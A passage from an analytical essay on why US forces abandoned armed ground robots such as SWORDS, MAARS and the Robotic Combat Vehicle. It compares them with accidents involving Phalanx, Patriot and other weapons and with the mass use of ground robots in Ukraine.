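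This reply to the Predator comparison is probably the strongest part of the paper, and it rests mostly on military need. The legal argument is weaker because "a robot can shoot second," as Joe Dyer of the robot maker iRobot put it. An operator behind a wall can wait for certainty while risking only a machine. Shay is right that the operator may be in danger too, but usually in less danger than a soldier in the doorway. The doctrinal argument would not apply to a war between armies on a battlefield with few civilians. Shay wrote three years after the robots went behind the sandbags, so the paper did not cause that decision, but it does show that some of the resistance was unrelated to technical faults such as loose wires.

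### Gladiator

The Marine Corps had run into uncommanded movements before the Army did. Its robot, Gladiator, was almost the size of an all-terrain vehicle and was meant to scout ahead of infantry on foot, breach obstacles and fire machine guns or rockets while its operator stayed under cover. It grew out of a joint requirement with the Army in the 1990s, but the Army then committed to Future Combat Systems, a much larger plan, and the Marines decided they could not wait. Colonel Terry Griffin, who managed the programme, told Tiron in *Marine Gladiator charges ahead*, "So we settled for much less capability."

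The Marines planned to try Gladiator in Iraq in 2003 or 2004. McConnell, an official whose division handled ground robots, cancelled the trial during the last stages of training because the weapon "did a couple of uncommanded movements". In Defense Media Network's *Marine Corps Unmanned Systems*, McConnell says that nobody was hurt or endangered and that the software was not mature enough. McConnell also thought the experiments had shown that an operator could run a robot safely among troops, given good sensors and thorough training.

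Development continued regardless, and in February 2005 Carnegie Mellon University won a $26.4 million contract to deliver six vehicles by July 2007, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *CMU building armored robot for U.S. Marines* (2005). Carnegie Mellon University (2005) expected the Marines to buy as many as 200. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) lists about $19.5 million for Gladiator over fiscal years 2005 to 2007, and plans for a first production contract. It lists no funding after fiscal year 2007.

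Those zeros alone do not show that anyone had cancelled the robot, because the money came from a central Pentagon robotics fund. In 2004 the services had agreed to pay for this stage of development themselves once the current projects were finished, so from 2008 the Marine Corps would have had to find the money in its own budget. It was spending on robots for dealing with roadside bombs, and according to Defense Media Network it went from none to several hundred in ten years. Around 2011 McConnell said that the Corps had not looked at armed ground robots in almost a decade. The Marines were also trying to slim down the forces they sent overseas, and robots took up space in transit.

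Immature software stopped the trial in Iraq, but it does not fully explain why the programme ended, because the Pentagon funded three more years of work after the fault appeared. When the Marines had to pay for the programme, they had a more urgent use for robots.

### Future Combat Systems and the MULE

The Army's own plan, Future Combat Systems, was far more ambitious. It called for a family of crewed and crewless vehicles that would share one network, and Strange Horizons valued the program at $127 billion in 2008. The main ground robot was the MULE, a 2.5-ton vehicle from Lockheed Martin with six wheels and a motor in each hub. Most versions would carry equipment or clear mines, but one would carry a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. The robots were to find their own way over rough ground, but a contractor working on the software told the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that a person would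 decide who was friend or foe for the foreseeable future.

England refused to include the MULE in a trial he was running in August 2009. Designers had kept adding features, including communications systems, until the robot was too heavy for the job. A Chinook helicopter could still lift it, but not together with the platoon it was supposed to support. England wanted a smaller robot that served a single squad, without "too many bells and whistles".

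The Army began cancelling Future Combat Systems vehicles that year, and in 2011 it dropped the navigation system meant to steer the robots. Writers still disagree about whether Army culture or technical and money problems did more to end the plan. The armed MULE was never developed far enough for soldiers to distrust it. England's complaint suggests that its intended users did not need the robot the Army was designing, which would have counted against it at almost any price.

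### MAARS

England persuaded Foster-Miller, by then part of the defence company QinetiQ, to design a successor to SWORDS that addressed complaints about the original. The new robot, MAARS, had a heavier machine gun, grenade launchers and a lower centre of gravity. The operator's screen showed where the gun was pointing and where friendly troops were, and a lock prevented the gun from firing towards the operator unless somebody overrode it. The control unit weighed 10 pounds and replaced a 50-pound suitcase. MAARS could also carry beanbag rounds, pepper spray and a dazzling laser, so an operator could warn people before shooting at them.

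MAARS seems to have worked. In 2010 it moved through a mock village at Fort Benning and laid down covering fire, which according to Magnuson is what it was supposed to do. Defense Media Network's *Devil Droids* describes a Marine squad using it in an experiment in Hawaii that summer. About a year later, three Army units were preparing to take it to Afghanistan to guard bases, but only with non-lethal weapons. The Army's test centre had given it several limited safety approvals, none of which covered live ammunition.

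Soldiers who tested robots of this kind also found that they could sneak up behind one and tip it over, or throw a blanket over its cameras. Critics had made the same point about SWORDS in *Gun-toting robots*, suggesting that a child with a baseball bat might disable it, or insurgents might load it on to a truck and drive off. Don Sando of the Army's infantry and armour centre said soldiers must stay close and cover the robot. This can prevent such attacks, but it gives up some of the advantage of sending a machine forward.

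MAARS received only research money and never became a formal Army programme that would have to be cancelled, so nobody announced its end. Robert Moses, who ran iRobot's government robot business, told Seffers that the company had not built an armed robot because Army doctrine had no place for one. Around the mid-2010s, Magnuson wrote that the American inventory had no armed ground robots and that officials rarely discussed them in public.

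The Army's decision on MAARS suggests that technical faults alone did not stop SWORDS. Engineers corrected the known problems and the new robot performed well in front of Army officers, but the Army still did not buy it. Marine experimenters had more general doubts. Vince Goulding of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory complained of a wide gap between what sellers promised and what their robots could do, and said he was "a little antsy" about giving a computer-driven machine a rifle. Demand for base guards was also shrinking, because American forces were leaving Iraq and would soon start to leave Afghanistan. Distrust and lack of need are hard to separate here, since an army that needed MAARS badly would probably have pushed through the live-fire approval.

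### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

In 2019 the Army started again with much bigger machines. The Robotic Combat Vehicle was to scout ahead of tanks and guard their flanks, controlled by operators in crewed vehicles nearby. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the original plan for three sizes. The light version would weigh up to 10 tons and be cheap enough to lose, while the heavy one, at 20 to 30 tons, would have to survive as well as a crewed vehicle. In January 2020 the Army ordered four light prototypes from QinetiQ and four medium ones from Textron. By 2023 it was concentrating on the light version, and in 2024 it settled on a single chassis, which four companies competed to build. The Army expected to choose one of them in March 2025 and give the first vehicles to a unit in fiscal year 2028.

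The software lagged behind the vehicles. After a test in June 2024, one official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Another said that soldiers often had to intervene. But DARPA's RACER vehicles had already handled unfamiliar terrain in Texas. Part of the problem was that the Army had committed to a software package developed inside the government. Industry and the Senate Armed Services Committee both complained that the Army was neglecting commercial alternatives.

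Textron's Ripsaw 3 won the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle competition, but in the spring of 2025 the Army stopped the programme before signing the contract. In Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, an Army source said the service still wanted robotic combat vehicles but did not want to depend on one company and pay "almost $3 million per copy". Army leaders had also been looking for programmes to cut in a Pentagon exercise that moved 8% of the budget to higher priorities.

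Price is a more convincing reason here than it was for SWORDS, because the Army had designed the light version to be expendable and a commander will not treat a $3 million machine that way. Cheap drones make the price harder to justify. If a small explosive drone costs $500, an enemy could buy 6,000 for the price of one robot. None of the officials Breaking Defense quoted mentioned drones, but by 2025 nobody planning an armoured vehicle could ignore them.

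The drone argument is weaker than it seems, because it applies just as well to tanks, which cost more and carry crews. In the same round of decisions, the Army said it would speed up a new version of the Abrams tank and the replacement for the Bradley, its main infantry fighting vehicle. If drones were the deciding concern, one might expect the Army to prefer the vehicle with no crew to lose. Someone who favors the service-identity explanation could see this as an old preference for crewed vehicles. But the Army also ended production of a new light tank, the M10 Booker, and cut back several other crewed vehicles, so the robot was not singled out.

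In 2025 Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, told Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll that cancelling the Robotic Combat Vehicle was "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. She had a local reason to object, because the Ripsaw family came from Howe & Howe, a Textron subsidiary in her home state of Maine. But Congress had also wanted such machines for a long time, and its goal, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) quotes, was to make a third of ground combat vehicles crewless by 2015.

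### Cheaper robots in 2026

By August 2025 the Army had replaced the programme with one called Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicles. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* (2026), from a company that organises defence conferences, reports a limit of $650,000 per vehicle, less than a quarter of the old price. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service had asked whether the Army was learning from the use of ground robots in Ukraine. The price limit suggests that it was, since it favours vehicles that a unit could lose in large numbers. A $500 drone costs less than a thousandth of that limit. The Army would have to buy several hundred vehicles before it was possible to conclude that price had been the main obstacle.

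The state of the software may no longer be a reason to hold back, as it was in 2024, now that soldiers have scouted with DARPA's vehicles. Companies are also offering armed ground robots again. Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Eyes Armed UGV with 30mm Cannon* covers a robot from AM General, the maker of the Humvee, that would shoot down drones with a cannon and missiles. The article lists cost and the need for clear rules on releasing weapons among the hurdles. Army Recognition's *Textron Reveals RIPSAW M1 Robotic Vehicle for U.S. Marines* describes a smaller relative of the cancelled vehicle that can carry 2,000 pounds of sensors, supplies or weapons.

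The Marine Corps is more cautious than its suppliers. Seck, in *The Marines' unmanned ground vehicle will look a lot like the Army's*, reports that after several years of experiments the Corps decided it wanted a ground robot and began writing the requirement for a multi-purpose one. Sanchez (2026), in *MDM 2026*, reports that Colonel Kenneth Jones of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory advised industry in May to keep the technology simple and start with logistics. On that plan the robot would carry supplies first, and a gun could come later. McConnell predicted in about 2011 that Marines would do this on their own, adding a remotely controlled weapon soon after they got a robot truck.

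The Marines already have one armed vehicle without a crew, ROGUE Fires, which carries anti-ship missiles on the chassis of a light truck with no cab. BriefGlance's *Marines' Robotic Rocket Launcher Masters GPS-Denied Warfare* describes recent work to let it drive itself where GPS is unavailable. It is a ground robot, yet it has drawn little of the unease that surrounded SWORDS. It stays hidden far from the ships it targets, and no infantry squad has to walk beside it.

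Its acceptance suggests that American forces resisted only some kinds of armed crewless vehicles. The five robots in the table were all meant to fight close to their own troops.

| Programme | What it produced | Money | Stated reason for stopping | Explanation it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladiator, Marine Corps | Prototypes; the Marines cancelled a trial in Iraq | $26.4 million development contract | Software that moved the weapon without a command | Immature technology for the trial, then more urgent needs |
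| SWORDS, Army | Three robots in fixed positions in Iraq | About $2 million to develop, then $200,000 each | Technical problems, lost confidence and no funding | Distrust, since the faults were fixable and the price was low |
| Armed MULE, Army | No armed robot in service | Part of a $127 billion plan | Fell with Future Combat Systems; too heavy, according to England | Lack of need for that design, and cost |
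| MAARS, Army and Marine Corps | Working robots for tests and demonstrations | Research money only | None announced | Distrust of live fire, and shrinking need |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle, Army | Prototypes from several companies | Almost $3 million per vehicle | Price and dependence on one company | Price, with immature software |

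## Fear of accidents as the explanation, and which accidents stopped a weapon

SWORDS and Gladiator both moved without a command. Neither hurt anybody, but the Marines cancelled Gladiator's trial in Iraq and the Army kept SWORDS behind sandbags. Fear of accidents would explain both reactions. An armed ground robot moves among its own soldiers, so if it turns and fires, it may well hit one of them in front of the others. Officers then have to answer for the death, and the programme probably ends. A Predator crash in Afghanistan doesn't hurt the crew, who are in Nevada.

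Much of the difference comes from how close friendly soldiers are to the weapon. Ten soldiers, each half a metre wide, spread around a gun at a distance of 10 metres fill about 8% of the circle around it. One round fired at chest height in a random direction therefore has about an 8% chance of hitting one of them. A gun that keeps firing as it swings through a quarter-circle would sweep across two or three. Friendly forces are usually much further away from a drone or a warship.

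This explanation overlaps with controllability, but a commander may believe that a robot will behave properly 99,999 times in 100,000 and still refuse it because the one failure would kill a soldier and end a career. Since the 1980s, militaries have done almost the opposite of what fear of accidents predicts, which is that they would give up weapons that kill their own people and keep those whose accidents hurt nobody.

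### Why complex weapons fail

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Somebody had left an emergency valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Another valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

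Weapons also have an enemy trying to make them fail. Scharre suggests judging them by their "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do from when it starts to go wrong until a human stops it. That depends on how much ammunition it carries, how fast it fires, how far it can travel and who is nearby. For example, the American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen, while the Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both misidentified radars in the same way, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. A software fault is also repeated in every copy of a weapon, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

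SWORDS was fairly harmless on most of these measures, and was more worrying than a Phalanx only because people stood near it. It carried enough ammunition for perhaps half a minute of fire, a soldier had to press the button, and it had a kill switch. A Phalanx in automatic mode can fire more than four times that many rounds in 21 seconds, without anyone ordering each burst.

Other scholars are less fatalistic than Perrow. They point to the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, whose crews have kept excellent safety records by deferring to whoever knows most and learning from failures. An army can learn little this way from only three robots. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both schools take too narrow a view of weapons that depend on software, and examines flaws in how militaries buy and develop them. SWORDS fits this account, since Fahey blamed its faults on engineering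 steps the Army skipped in its haste.

### Ship defences

The deadliest accident with an automated ship defence happened under human control. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for a fighter diving towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and that sailors under stress had misread the information. The Navy kept Aegis and continued building ships equipped with it.

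The dead were Iranian and other foreign civilians, but the next year a Phalanx gun killed an American officer, the kind of accident that a defender of the accident explanation might expect to end a programme. In October 1989 the cargo ship USS El Paso and the assault ship USS Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. El Paso's Phalanx hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of the Iwo Jima and killed its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and another sailor was hurt. The gun seems to have followed its rules, since a falling drone can still be close and fast enough to look like a threat. Six years earlier, debris from another drone that a Phalanx had shot down hit the frigate USS Antrim and killed a civilian instructor.

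Phalanx also fired on the wrong object in combat. On 25 February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, material that confuses radar-guided missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The Phalanx "malfunctioned" and fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, and one went through an empty cabin. Nobody was hurt, and the account gives no cause for the malfunction.

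In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri used its Phalanx gun to shoot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for it, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The two airmen ejected, and the Yugiri's boat picked them up. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, and officials stopped the ships from firing live ammunition during the inquiry. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the inquiry blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the shot before anyone confirmed where the aircraft was, and the captain, who had missed the mistake. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* adds that the cameras on later versions of Phalanx also help crews recognise friendly aircraft.

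The US Navy had a similar accident just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both airmen ejected. The cruiser also narrowly missed another jet, according to the command investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic. Aegis destroyers nevertheless shot down missiles and drones in the 2026 war with Iran.

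### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, four years before SWORDS arrived there, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado in late March. Scharre describes three safeguards that failed together. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The coded signal that should have identified the jet as friendly did not work. The operator, who had to approve the shot, accepted the computer's classification. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". But an internal Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting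 the system without question".

After that, commanders kept the launchers on standby. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and an operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for a shot. In Scharre's account the battery was in automatic mode, so that step amounted to an order to fire, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and a headquarters then repeated the error. In both accounts, human and machine errors compounded each other.

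The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought that Patriot's design suited a different war. Engineers had made the system largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, and the Army trained crews to trust the software. In Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Some 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so an error rate of one in a million could have been enough to shoot down several. The US Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, and called this rate "unacceptable".

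The Navy was distressed. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic modes. An American pilot had also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

None of this threatened Patriot's place in the Army. The Defense Science Board called its missile defence "a substantial success" because crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. The board wanted operators to have more control and the Pentagon to repair the identification system, which had already performed poorly in exercises. It also advised the Army to maintain and upgrade Patriot, which would be its main air and missile defence for years to come. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that the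 human side of automation is often the hardest to get right. The Army evidently took that as a reason to train Patriot crews better, but it did not do the same for SWORDS.

Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six airmen ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares the incident with the shootdowns by Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg. It is not clear that automation was to blame in Kuwait, and operators can also mistake a friend for an enemy without it.

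### A gun that turned on its own line

The kind of accident that people feared from SWORDS happened in 2007 with a different weapon. On 12 October, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, eight twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a line facing north, 20 metres apart. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), it was the soldiers' first day of live-fire training, and technicians had just finished repairing one of the guns. When that gun fired, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left, which would have pointed it along the line. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds, while the Mail & Guardian reports a burst of an eighth of a second, and either would have been too short for anyone to reach a kill switch.

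The inquiry attributed the accident to a broken part, not to the software, as early speculation had. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a link between the hand control and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, also suspected negligence by the crew. He thought they had not fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit.

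This accident was far worse than anything SWORDS did. Many of the guns shared the fault, the weapon killed soldiers on its own side, and people across the country heard about it. The army stopped firing all its 35mm guns, and the inquiry recommended a safer redesign and new acceptance tests. But Army Technology reported that the army later bought spare parts for the same guns. In 2014 it hired the German company Rheinmetall to modernise some of them, according to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*.

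The gun was not a robot, and its crew was meant to be standing beside it, so it is a useful comparison for considering the accident apart from the novelty of the machine. Armies also tolerate accidental deaths on the ground when people pull the trigger. The US Department of Defense's account of the 1991 Gulf War describes how American tank crews, mostly in darkness or bad weather, repeatedly hit American tanks and troop carriers over two days. It attributes a total of 11 deaths to those shots. The Army looked for better ways to identify its own vehicles, and nobody suggested giving up tanks.

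Militaries have a reason to treat the cases differently. If a tank crew fires at the wrong vehicle, commanders can investigate that crew, but if a robot moves by itself, they have to worry about every robot of the same type. Still, the South African army had better grounds for the same worry about its guns, and it kept using them after inspecting them.

### Drones and drone boats

Large armed drones crashed far more often than most crewed aircraft. In 2012 Bloomberg reported that the Air Force's Predators, Reapers and unarmed Global Hawks had about 9.3 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, roughly three times the average for the whole Air Force. The fighter fleets had lower rates, though they had decades of experience behind them. Keeping 65 drones in the air around the clock takes about 570,000 flight hours a year, so even half the 2012 rate would mean about 26 serious accidents annually.

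The Washington Post counted more than 400 crashes of large American military drones between 2001 and 2014, and found that none had killed anybody. The same number of crashes in a crewed fleet would have caused an outcry. This supports the accident explanation. The Air Force could accept the losses, keep buying drones and let engineers improve them in service, a chance the Army never gave SWORDS.

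But drone crews have also killed troops on their own side. In April 2011, a Predator crew mistook a Marine and a Navy medic in Afghanistan for Taliban fighters and killed both. The military investigated the communication between the crew, the analysts watching the video and the troops on the ground, and kept flying Predators. So the fact that a drone can crash without hurting anyone explains only part of why militaries tolerate drones.

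Drone boats are the best recent test of this explanation, because the US Navy had not yet adopted them in numbers when they began to fail. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, described a test off California in July 2025 in which one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) reported that in a test some weeks earlier, a support boat had capsized and thrown its captain into the sea. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) reported that human error had contributed to the failures and that the Pentagon remained committed to the programme.

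These mishaps were more dramatic than a loose wire in a gun mount. The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* notes that Congress provided nearly $5 billion for maritime autonomous systems that same summer. The vote came before the collision was public knowledge, so it shows how much support the programme already had when the boats failed, but not that legislators excused the accidents.

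### Which weapons survived

| Weapon and accident | Deaths | Main cause | What became of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | Crew misread correct data | Kept, and fitted to more ships |
| Phalanx, USS El Paso, 1989 | 1 | Gun fired again at a falling target | Kept |
| Phalanx, USS Jarrett, 1991 | 0 | Unexplained malfunction in automatic mode | Kept |
| Phalanx, Yugiri, 1996 | 0 | Officer ordered fire too early | Live fire paused, then later versions improved |
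| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | Misidentification, poor displays and too much trust | Automatic modes restricted, then upgraded |
| South African 35mm gun, 2007 | 9 | Broken mechanical part | Withdrawn, then repaired and partly modernised |
| Predator, friendly fire, 2011 | 2 | Crew mistook Americans for Taliban | Kept |
| Drone boats, 2025 | 0 | Software and human error | Programme continued |
| Gladiator, about 2003 | 0 | Immature software | Trial cancelled, and funding ended later |
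| SWORDS, by 2007 | 0 | Wiring, soldering and a burnt-out motor | Confined to fixed positions and never bought in numbers |

Every weapon in the table that killed somebody stayed in service, and the two that were dropped were ground robots that had hurt nobody. This is partly a selection effect. A weapon in service for decades fires far more often than a prototype, so it will have more fatal accidents, and by definition it has survived them. The deaths therefore did not help the weapons survive, but they do show that even a terrible accident is not enough to remove a weapon that a military has already adopted.

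One explanation is that established weapons have defenders. By 2003 Patriot had battalions, a programme office, a manufacturer and officers who had spent their careers on it, and when it failed, they investigated and asked for money to fix it. SWORDS had a small office and three robots in the field. Having defenders seems to matter more than being in service. Crashes during testing of the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, killed 30 people before the Marine Corps had adopted it, but the Marines wanted it badly and pushed it through. The drone boats also had powerful backers and continued after their accidents.

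Another possible explanation is that militaries keep using weapons after accidents when they cannot do without them. Patriot is the clearest example. The Defense Science Board weighed three deaths against nine missiles that did no harm and concluded that the Army needed Patriot for years. Phalanx was likewise a ship's last defense against a missile. The South African guns fit this explanation less well, because South Africa faced no obvious threat from the air in 2007, yet its army kept guns that had just killed nine of its soldiers. The army also had smaller 23mm anti-aircraft guns, according to Army Technology, though replacing 48 of the larger ones would have been expensive. It may have kept the larger guns as much from inertia as from need.

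The accident may have been a pretext for stopping SWORDS, but it more likely gave people who already had doubts a reason that nobody in the Army cared enough to challenge. MAARS is the best evidence for a pretext, since the Army passed it over too, although it had no reported accident. Gladiator's funding continued for about three years after its uncommanded movements. Both cases suggest that the programmes would have stopped without any accident. But Fahey sounded sincere when he said everybody had lost confidence in SWORDS, and nobody has produced evidence that an official used the movements as an excuse while privately thinking the robot safe.

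Fear of accidents changed how militaries used their weapons, even when it did not decide whether they kept them. Commanders took Patriot out of automatic mode, Japan suspended live fire, and captains in the Persian Gulf kept Phalanx in manual. SWORDS, kept behind sandbags, was similarly restricted. But a Patriot whose operator must approve each shot can still bring down a missile, and a crew with warning can still switch Phalanx out of manual. A ground robot is useful mainly because it can go round a corner ahead of the infantry, and a commander who fears accidents will not allow that.

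## Military need and price as the explanation, and ground robots in Ukraine

The explanation from military need and price is that militaries will accept almost any weapon once the alternative would lose more lives or cost more money. If a commander refuses to send a robot round a corner, for example, a soldier has to go instead, which is harder to accept when fewer soldiers come back. On this view, identity, distrust and fear of accidents decide whether militaries accept a weapon only when little is at stake.

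Suppose one robot can do a job that would otherwise take n soldiers. Each trip costs the army c in operators' time, power and repairs. The enemy destroys the robot with probability q, and a replacement costs P. Each soldier on the same trip would face a probability d of death or injury, and the army would spend up to V to prevent one such casualty. It should send the robot when

c + qP < n × d × V

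In peacetime there is no enemy, so q and d are zero. The right-hand side is then zero while the army still pays c, so no robot passes the test, however cheap it is. On a road that enemy drones watch all day, d may be one in ten, and a robot that often fails to return can still be worth sending.

Much of the American record fits this explanation. Roadside bombs killed soldiers who had to deal with them by hand, and the Army bought thousands of bomb disposal robots. A SWORDS robot behind sandbags replaced a gunner who was in only moderate danger, and the Army could also call on aircraft and artillery, so the robot probably prevented too few casualties for anyone to push hard for it. The Robotic Combat Vehicle was meant for a war that had not started, so the need for it was less urgent.

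This reasoning is hard to test because nobody can observe V. Whenever an army turns down a robot, defenders of the explanation can say that the danger was too small or that the army did not value the lives enough. The formula also leaves out the cost of changing the army itself.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, who later ran the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, argued that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change its recruitment, training and habits to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies copied them. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while younger groups did. In his account, organisations adapt more easily if they are young, spend on experiments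 and define their purpose broadly.

A small ground robot is cheap, so most of the burden of adopting it, in Horowitz's sense, is organisational. An army has to train operators, set up workshops, find radio channels and work out tactics. If need alone decides adoption, every army under the same fire should adopt robots at about the same rate. If organisation matters too, new units should adopt them faster than old ones.

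### The last few miles

In Ukraine, d became very large. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine becomes world leader in unmanned ground vehicles* attributes the rise of ground robots there to "kill zones" 5 to 30 miles deep along the front, where both sides destroy vehicles of any kind. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that lorries unload well to the rear, pickups and motorcycles take the loads further, and soldiers carry them the rest of the way. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave a position.

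Armoured vehicles might have done some of this work, but Ukraine does not have enough of them. Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, puts the shortage of armoured medical vehicles at 80%. Without robots, stretcher parties would therefore have to carry many of the wounded.

Adoption still took time. Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, but the Ukrainian government did not pay for its first ground robots until November 2024, five months after it had created a separate branch for crewless weapons, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Some units started sooner. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) quotes Mykola Zinkevych, a volunteer who had been a driver-medic and then led assault groups, as saying that his battalion commander ordered him to start developing ground robots in about May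 2024. His brigade, the 3rd Assault Brigade, had grown out of volunteer units formed after the invasion. Horowitz would expect such a young organisation to adapt quickly, and it became one of the leading users of ground robots.

After that, growth was fast. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives the defence ministry's figures for 2026.

| Month | Missions | Average per day |
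|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |

The total for the year had passed 100,000 by 20 August. Between January and May the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230, and more than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers now supply them. Units earn points for each verified mission and can exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to log as many missions as they can. Verification should limit made-up missions, but it cannot show that every mission was necessary.

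In May, C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) reported a plan to buy 25,000 ground robots by the end of June. At the end of September, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) put the fleet at several thousand. Either deliveries fell short of the plan or robots are lost very quickly at the front, and probably both.

### What the robots are for

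Nearly all of these missions move supplies or wounded people. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, according to Bidochko, about 95% of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. If the whole army had the same mix, about 500 of August's missions would have been combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026, and it reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Khartiia, a National Guard brigade known for its robot attacks, also reports that logistics is its robots' most important role.

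The small share of combat missions includes an attack without infantry near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, which a Khartiia spokesman announced on 20 December 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* describes "dozens" of machines, including ground robots with machine guns. An FPV drone is a small aircraft, usually explosive, that a pilot steers through its camera. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* cites a Wall Street Journal account of 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. Russian FPV drones targeted the robots during the attack.

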